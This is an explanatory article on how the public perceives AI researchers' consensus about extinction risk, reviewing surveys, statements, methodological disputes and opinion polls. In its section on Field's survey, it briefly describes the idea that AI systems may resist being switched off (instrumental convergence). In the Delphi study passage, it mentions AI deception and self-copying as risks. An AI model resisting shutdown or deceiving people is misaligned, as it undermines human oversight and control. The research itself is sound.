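# Public Perception of Expert Consensus on AI Extinction Risk

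## What perceived expert consensus is and how it is measured

Public perception of expert consensus on AI extinction risk is what ordinary people believe AI experts think about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Someone who hears on the news that AI might end humanity may assume that most experts share the worry, or that only a few fringe figures do. Researchers ask whether such assumptions are accurate and whether correcting them changes how worried people are. Social scientists have asked the same questions about climate change for more than a decade, and most of the theory and measuring tools come from their work.

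Strictly, extinction risk means the chance that AI causes human extinction. Many surveys of researchers add "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

### The 2023 statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single sentence, the signatories declare that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

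*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. The chief executives of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign, including LeCun, who led the company's AI research at the time.

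The organisers said they aimed to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took severe risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that even people inside the AI community wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers". This is a claim about perceived consensus, that people underestimate how many experts are concerned, and Hendrycks based it on what colleagues would admit in private rather than on a survey. Opponents responded immediately, with Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute calling the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

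The statement is an expert warning, in which named people state a concern. A consensus message gives the share of experts who agree, as in the famous "97% of climate scientists." The statement has 350 signatures, but nobody knows how many AI researchers read it and declined to sign, so it doesn't show what share of the field agrees. It also gives no probability, so a signer could have put the risk at 1% or at 90%. Hendrycks kept it short to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies.

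A list of names alone can change people's view of where a field stands. The organisers of the Oregon Global Warming Petition Project, a debunked petition, claim the signatures of 31,487 American scientists who deny man-made climate change. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two experiments in which Americans were shown the petition. In the larger one, with 755 participants, people who saw it estimated agreement among climate scientists at 63% on average, compared with 72% in the control group. The Center for AI Safety verified its signatories by email or personal contact, so its list resembles the petition only in form. But that form is enough to affect perceived consensus, since readers of the petition inferred the share of scientists who agree from a count of signatures, without knowing how many scientists there were in total.

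### Why people look to experts

Hardly anyone outside the field can check the arguments about AI and extinction, or those in most other areas of science. A layperson who cannot judge "what is true" can still ask "whom to believe", as *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* puts it. People prefer to rely on the combined judgment of several experts, according to *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, and a one-line summary of expert opinion also spares them the work of learning the science. Psychologists call this rule of thumb "consensus implies correctness".

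Expert consensus is sometimes wrong. Geologists dismissed continental drift for decades after a meteorologist proposed it around 1910, and doctors blamed ulcers on stress and eating habits until researchers discovered the responsible bacterium in 1982. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives both examples but maintains that people generally have to rely on expert consensus where one exists.

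What most AI researchers think about extinction risk is useful evidence for a layperson, but it is weaker evidence than climate scientists' agreement about warming they have already measured, because the AI researchers are forecasting something that has never happened. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and cautions that, although they are experts in AI research, they may have no particular skill at forecasting.

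### Beliefs about AI and beliefs about experts

A first-order belief is about the world, such as "AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction." A second-order belief is about what other people believe, such as "Most AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more." Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, collected first-order beliefs from 2,407 US adults in June 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, the mean was 26%, and the most common answer was about 1%. Comparing these figures with AI researchers' answers shows how closely the two groups agree, but not whether the public knows what researchers think. Someone could answer 1% while believing that most researchers would answer 30% and are wrong.

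Climate pollsters sometimes ask the same people for their own views and for their estimates of other people's views. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans surveyed in November 2025 were at least somewhat worried about global warming. When asked how many Americans were worried, 61% of respondents guessed too low and 8% came close.

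Perceived consensus is a second-order belief about experts: a member of the public's estimate of the share of experts who accept a proposition. Call that estimate P. Expert agreement, A, is the share who accept the proposition in a survey of a defined group. The consensus gap is the difference between them:

G = P − A

A negative gap means that the person underestimates agreement. Suppose 600 of 1,000 surveyed researchers accept a proposition, so A is 60%. Someone who guesses 35% has a gap of −25 points, and someone who guesses 85% has a gap of +25 points. Their average gap is zero even though both guesses are far off, so an average gap is of little use without the spread of guesses.

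### Agreement on what, and among whom

The formula needs a proposition and a group, and for AI neither comes ready-made. Climate researchers mostly ask about one proposition, that human-caused climate change is happening. "Experts think AI could cause extinction" might stand for any of these:

- The risk is above zero.
- The risk is at least 5%.
- Reducing the risk should be a global priority.
- Extinction is the thing about AI that worries me most.

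The last three all presuppose that the risk is above zero, but a person can accept one and reject another. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% may sign the 2023 statement because the loss would be so vast. Another who puts it at 10% may refuse because she sees no useful way to reduce it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book against building superhuman AI, argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm. Many people would agree, but that is a judgment about priorities, which a researcher does not make just by reporting a 5% probability.

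Survey answers do diverge in this way. In the 2023 survey, 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, assuming that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Yet when Grace and colleagues ranked eleven worries by how much extreme concern they drew, a catastrophe from a powerful AI with wrongly set goals came seventh. The American public's answers diverge similarly. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, while 68% worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" at most.

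The same guess can therefore produce very different gaps. If someone thinks that 60% of AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction, her gap is +2 points when "serious" means at least 5% (A = 58%), but +22 points when it means at least 10% (A = 38% on the same survey question).

Smaller differences in wording also matter. *Questionnaire Design Effects in Climate Surveys* (Schwarz, 2014) reports an experiment with 2,041 Democrats and Republicans. Respondents from both parties perceived less scientific consensus when the questionnaire used the term "global warming" instead of "climate change".

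The choice of experts affects A just as much. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier study of forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100, in which the median was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with strong track records in forecasting), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. People interested in the subject can give even higher estimates. Before a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the risk in the 40–60% band. The question was adapted from one on which AI researchers had given a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in wording, answer format and date.

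Small panels are less reliable measures of expert consensus. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts, and three said no, so inviting one different expert could have reversed the majority.

When a pollster says "AI experts", one respondent may picture professors and another the heads of companies. The category is hard to define even for the Center for AI Safety, which sorted its signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It put Amodei in the first group and Altman in the second, along with a congressman and the climate writer Bill McKibben. Unless the pollster names the group that the expert survey covered, P and A can refer to different people, and the difference between them is then not meaningful.

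### Ways of asking

The most common tool is a slider that participants drag to a number from 0 to 100. Logemann and colleagues use a typical wording, "what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening". In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) asked for the estimate at the start of a survey and again at the end, after a message about the consensus, to track how far the estimates moved. A slider measures P in the same units as the formula.

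The slider also draws a number from people who have none in mind. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) used a second slider to ask how certain people were of their answer. Participants who had seen no message about scientists estimated agreement at 63% and put their certainty at about 49 out of 100. A "don't know" button helps, and 24% of respondents chose it when Leiserowitz and colleagues offered one with their slider on other Americans' worry.

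People who are unsure also err in a predictable direction. *Quirks of cognition* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 100,000 estimates of the size of demographic groups in 22 countries and found that people shift uncertain estimates toward a middling value, guessing too high for small groups and too low for large ones. They make the same mistake on non-demographic questions, such as how many Americans own a washing machine. Part of the gap between perceived and actual agreement on climate, where actual agreement is close to 100%, would therefore appear even if nobody had misled the public. On AI, the effect would depend on the proposition, hardly mattering where about half of researchers agree and pushing guesses upward where only a few do.

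Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, accept this account but think it is incomplete. In their experiments, Black faces made up 45% of the faces on display, yet participants estimated the share at above 50%. A pull toward the middle would not have taken estimates past 50%. They attribute the overestimate to minorities standing out in attention and memory. If that also applies to opinions, a few famous experts with frightening views could influence the public's estimates more than their numbers warrant, but the experiments tested only faces, so the analogy is tentative.

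Other surveys offer a choice between statements. In the April 2026 *Climate Change in the American Mind* survey, 58% of Americans chose "Most scientists think global warming is happening" and 20% chose "There is a lot of disagreement among scientists" (Branch, 2026). Another 3% thought most scientists rejected global warming, and 19% did not know enough to say. This format records how many people don't know and is good for tracking trends, but it cannot measure the gap between perceived and actual consensus in percentage points, because "most" covers everything from 51% to 100%. Myers and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 42% of Americans believed that most scientists think global warming is happening, but only 22% put agreement among climate scientists above 80%. Stronger wording does not fix the problem: in an experiment by Myers and colleagues, people who had read that "an overwhelming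 majority" of climate scientists agree estimated agreement at 62%, no higher than people who had read nothing about it.

The choice format has a worse defect when it is used for AI. "Most researchers put the risk at 5% or more" and "there is a lot of disagreement among researchers" can both be true, so a respondent who picks "divided" is not necessarily wrong.

Pollsters can instead ask people to estimate experts' median probability of extinction, the value that the AI researcher in the middle of the field would give. Forecasting researchers already use a similar method called reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict one another's judgments. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends it for long-range questions. The polling question suits a subject on which experts hold probabilities and have no settled finding to endorse, but respondents must not confuse a percentage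 chance with a percentage of people, and the wording must clearly ask for the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI researchers' answers to one extinction question in the 2023 survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a guess of 15% would be close to the mean but three times the median.

A median also leaves out the spread of answers. It would be 5% if every researcher answered 5%, but it could also be 5% if nearly half answered zero and nearly half answered 90%. It doesn't show what people mean by their p(doom), the informal name for one person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. If Anyone Builds It points out that one person may give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think the world could prevent it but won't. A member of the public might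 guess the experts' median exactly and still not know which of these the experts meant.

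## What AI researchers say about extinction risk

Several surveys since 2023 have asked AI researchers about extinction or catastrophe, and the results can look contradictory. A newspaper could report that 3%, 58% or 78% of researchers take the danger seriously, depending on the survey it cites. Most of the difference comes from the questions, so judging whether the public misjudges expert opinion requires knowing what the researchers were asked.

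### The AI Impacts surveys

The most widely quoted number, a 5% chance of extinction, comes from a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It offered each person $50 to take part, and 15% responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

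The team wrote three versions of its main question about extinction and gave each respondent one of them at random:

- What is the probability that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.
- What is the probability of the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems"? The median was 10%.
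- What is the probability that AI advances will cause it within the next 100 years? The median was 5%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean as 14.4%.

The second version describes a narrower event than the first, because AI could also cause extinction while people still controlled it, for instance if they used it to build weapons. The narrower event cannot be more probable, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. Rounding may also exaggerate the difference, since people favour round numbers and the next one above 5% is 10%.

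Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for this outcome across 2,704 answers, compared with a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for "extremely good". The finding that 58% of researchers gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 5% chance comes from this question.

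Many AI researchers who are optimistic about AI also see a real possibility of disaster. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

Researchers' median estimates of extinction risk have barely changed over the years. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, every question about extinction or a comparable outcome had a median of 5% or 10%. But their forecasts of timing changed considerably. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. The earlier date leaves less time to prepare, so one might expect higher risk estimates. Perhaps researchers think the danger has little to do with timing, or 5% may just be the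 number people give when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

AI Impacts had not released the results of its 2024 round when it wrote the FAQ, which promised them "soon".

### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had published papers on AI and related subjects, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, which the team described as fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm". Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

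Accounts of this survey have appeared under several titles, so it is easy to count more than once. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the same 3,718 answers, which she coded as a member of the team. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* covers the same 4,260 respondents.

The team sorted the answers into 51 categories by hand, and the 3% for extinction depends partly on how it defined them. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI will not follow human values or obey human control, was a separate category with 4.0%. So were "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The safety category included the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. Together,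 the five categories cover at most 12% of answers, because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Extinction would not have ranked first even with broader categories, because malicious use and misuse would have merged too, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of bad or careless use. But 3% is a low estimate of how many researchers worry most about advanced AI going wrong.

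O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a "corrective" to the attention that existential risk gets. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" whose harms come mainly from the way people use it. The worries researchers listed support the claim about harms better than the claim that they see AI as a normal technology. In the survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, and people who believe that machines will inevitably match human intelligence hardly see AI as a normal technology. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, at 5% compared with 1% of those who did not.

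Like the AI Impacts respondents, these researchers were mostly positive. Tech Brew reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. Researchers who see more benefits than risks may still consider the risks high. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% perceived both high risks and high benefits.

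### Questions about catastrophe

The highest figure comes from the smallest survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those he contacted had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he was doing the project.

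Participants rated nine statements on a five-point scale, and 77% or 78% (Field gives both figures) agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, too few to account for this majority, and academics gave the same statement an average rating of 3.95.

However, the statement that 77% agreed with doesn't mention extinction or give a probability, so someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could still agree that the people building AI should keep it in mind. In addition, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both statements. They presumably thought that the risks deserve researchers' attention but that other people exaggerate them.

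Field found two broad outlooks. Some experts see future AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and others see it as an agent that may resist. The first group knew less about AI safety research. A central idea in that field is "instrumental convergence", which holds that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with arguments like this one.

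The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People could also read about safety because they are already worried. And when Field gave participants a short text to read, usually a warning about AI or technology, their views barely changed. Short excerpts are a poor substitute for knowing the literature, but if ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, reading some of them should have had more effect.

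*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these surveys, did collect probabilities, but for outcomes much broader than extinction. It was a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. These experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm of different severities over the next five years.

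The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. The highest average estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and spreading copies of themselves. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%. The panel still put all 24 risks above 5% when it assumed that people took practical steps to reduce them.

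These numbers are far higher than the AI Impacts median even though they cover only five years, but "catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. An expert could expect a cyberattack that expensive and still give human extinction no chance. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm when they rated the same risk, and that a small change to the definitions could push some risks below 10%. The Delphi method also affects how much experts agree, because participants see their peers' views before settling on an answer. This helps clear up misunderstandings, but it also means the final answers are not 272 independent opinions.

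### How the figures fit together

The table arranges the main results by proposition. The last row is an average probability, and all the others are shares of researchers.

| Proposition | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is what worries me most about AI | 3% | O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 |
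| AI has at least a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as extinction | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | Field, published 2025 |
| An extremely bad outcome such as extinction has at least a 5% chance, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 58% | Grace and colleagues, October 2023 |
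| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% or 78% | Field, published 2025 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years | 21.5% average probability | Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 |

The findings behind "Only 3% worry about extinction" and "most researchers see at least a 5% risk" are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance at some point in the future and be nearly certain that AI-generated misinformation is damaging elections now. AI Impacts would count her among the 58% who see at least a 5% risk. If the London team asked what worries her most, she would write "misinformation" and be counted among the 97% who named something other than extinction. If every researcher thought as she does, 100% would see at least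 a 5% risk and 0% would name extinction as their main worry.

The 3% figure therefore measures priorities. Reporting it as "only 3% worry about extinction" is wrong, because nobody asked the other 97% whether extinction worried them as well. The low figure fits AI Impacts' own ranking of worries, where an AI catastrophe came seventh.

The two surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at the field's most selective conferences, while O'Donovan and colleagues included researchers who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. This may explain some of the difference in tone, but the difference between the questions would be enough to explain the gap between 3% and 58%.

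### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

The survey behind the 5% figure has drawn the most criticism because the figure appears so often in the news. Some critics object to its funding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Critics suspect that this influenced the questions. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people assume. In the FAQ she adds that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. The funding is a good reason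 to check the survey for bias, but any bias would have to enter through the questions or the choice of respondents, both of which can be checked.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined his invitation after reading the questions. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume that machines will outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. This is a fair objection to the 58% figure, because a researcher who thinks such machines very unlikely might give a catastrophe a 10% chance if they arrive and a far smaller chance overall. But the three versions of the extinction question did not include this assumption, and their medians were also 5% or 10%.

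Another complaint is that the scenarios are vague. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. AI Impacts concedes part of this. Grace included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because she wanted to cover anything that would effectively end humanity's story, and she admits that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity" therefore overstate what the researchers said.

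The hardest question is whether the researchers who responded differ from those who did not. If 15% of the people contacted responded, the result for the whole group depends heavily on the other 85%. The share of everyone contacted who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher would be only about 9% if none of the nonrespondents did, and 94% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the 58% found among respondents is accurate for the whole group only if nonrespondents think much like them.

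AI Impacts has good evidence that the researchers who answered its survey are not very different from those who did not. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest. Those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so the result did not depend on people who were already worried. Some biases would tend to lower the estimate. For example, people who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk but responded less often than average.

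Dietterich doubts that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and if people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same number as everyone else, the number may owe little to expertise. Grace reports that researchers who have thought about it a lot give similar or somewhat higher answers, so the concern persists among them, but this doesn't show that it is well calibrated. Researchers' forecasts can change drastically with the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, they expected machines to be able to do all *tasks* better than people by 2047 but to be able to take over all *occupations* only by 2116, although the two questions are about nearly the same thing.

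Extinction estimates may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. The FAQ discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. Grace answers that a researcher who means a tiny number would probably type 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to type 5%. She also notes that nobody seems to have replicated the finding. If it holds up, comparing the public's estimates with the experts' would be meaningless unless both groups had answered in the same format.

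Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored her invitation. She pointed out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences and suggested that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply. AI Impacts had already widened its invitations from two conferences in 2022 to six venues in 2023. This had little effect on the answers about extinction, but none of the six venues specialises in ethics.

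O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability at all, because they think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Grace argues that even unreliable guesses are enough to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be very reassuring if it were true. She doesn't recommend relying on the exact figures.

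She also criticises the London survey, whose response rate she puts at 4%, based on the 4,260 responses analysed. O’Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6% because they count everyone who started the survey. Both figures are lower than the 15% for AI Impacts, and the London team offered no payment. The team accepts that people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative of the field.

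### Evidence from 2026

All four surveys predate the AI systems of 2026. AI Impacts' respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 when they answered in October 2023. The London survey, as Tech Brew notes, came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected it to take 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. But by July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

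The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it, and ask the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. They include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their warning doesn't mention extinction and, like the 2023 statement on extinction, it isn't a survey of experts.

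For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 prominent researchers in August and September 2025. Many expected AI to change the world more than all previous technological revolutions, because it would automate AI research and so speed up its own development. The interviews are useful for learning how these researchers reason, but the group is too small and too select to measure opinion in the field.

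In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the London survey two years earlier, about 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreed. The two results don't form a trend, because a person can oppose maximum speed without wanting to slow down. A preference for slowing down also doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is, since concern about jobs or the concentration of power could lead to the same answer.

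### A benchmark for public perception

Researchers largely agree that the risk deserves attention. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample and found broad agreement that research on reducing AI risks should get higher priority.

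AI researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Most researchers are much closer to LeCun, with median estimates of 5% or 10%, but even among them a tenfold difference between two people's estimates would not be unusual.

It is therefore clearly wrong to think that AI researchers dismiss the danger. It is also wrong to think that most of them expect extinction, because at least half gave it a chance of 10% or less on every version of the question. The belief that most researchers see at least a 10% chance is harder to judge, because the share was 38% on one of AI Impacts' questions and 51% on another.

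## Whether the public overestimates or underestimates agreement

Nobody can yet say whether the public overestimates or underestimates expert agreement on AI extinction risk. Surveys of researchers give a rough idea of how far experts agree, but measuring the consensus gap also requires the public's estimate, which hardly anyone has collected. No pollster is known to have asked a representative sample of the public what share of AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction, or what probability a typical researcher would give. Dan Hendrycks's view in 2023 that people underestimate agreement is therefore still a guess.

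Pollsters have asked Americans many times what they themselves think about the risk. These polls are indirect evidence of how much the public thinks experts agree, so they can rule out some possibilities but don't support stronger conclusions.

### Questions that come close

Large surveys about AI routinely omit questions about what experts think. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a national survey, in February–March and June–July 2026, with about 1,300 adults in each. The center asked how much people had heard about AI, how often they used it, whether the government should regulate it more, whether they wanted data centers nearby, and how AI would affect thirteen areas of life, from medical research to utility bills. It did not ask about AI experts' views or about extinction.

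*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. The researchers work in science communication, where questions about scientific consensus are common. They asked whether people had heard others say that AI can "hallucinate" (47% had) and how much of the policy debate should be about science rather than values (57%, on average). But the paper reports no question about how far AI scientists agree on anything.

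Some pollsters tell respondents what other people think instead of asking them to estimate it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. In one question, the pollsters told respondents that some officials worry about the national security risks of advanced models, then asked which policy they preferred. In another, they asked whether respondents agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Agreement was 84%, but the statement combines two claims, so a voter who thinks the risk is tiny might agree because she wants Congress to deal with it anyway.

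The nearest thing to a second-order question comes from a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26% thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. This figure measures beliefs about the leaders' motives and doesn't show how many experts the respondents thought were worried. Someone who dismisses Sam Altman's warnings as advertising may still think that most professors are sincerely afraid, while someone who finds Altman sincere may assume that nearly all other experts disagree with him.

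Landymore concludes that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying", but the 26% doesn't support so strong a claim, because the rest presumably include people who weren't sure. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must both distrust the leaders and share the concern. These people are unlikely to be worried simply because they take the leaders' word for it.

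Both polls also came at an unusual time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes AI companies in "full panic" about public hostility even before Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity this decade. One researcher resigned from Anthropic that month and, according to Landymore, claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call. The researcher's remark was a claim about what experts believe, and it reached a national audience, so it may well have raised perceived consensus. But without a measurement from before or after September, nobody can tell by how much, or whether the effect lasted.

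### What Americans think about the risk

The public's own views depend on question wording at least as much as researchers' views do. The table shows the range of results among American adults or voters.

| Question | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | Median 15%, mean 26% | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 59% agree | Rethink Priorities, June 2023 |
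| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat | YouGov, 2023 |
| Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction? | 16% include AI | YouGov, August 2025 |
| How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat | Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% say likely | The Argument, May–June 2026 |
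| What is the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | About two-thirds say at least "moderate" | Politico, September 2026 |
| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |

The table's first figure, 15%, is a probability, and its last, 73%, is a share of people, so the two don't show a rise in alarm. Quinnipiac also worded its question mildly, asking whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival. The 73% combines the 38% of respondents who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can give the second answer.

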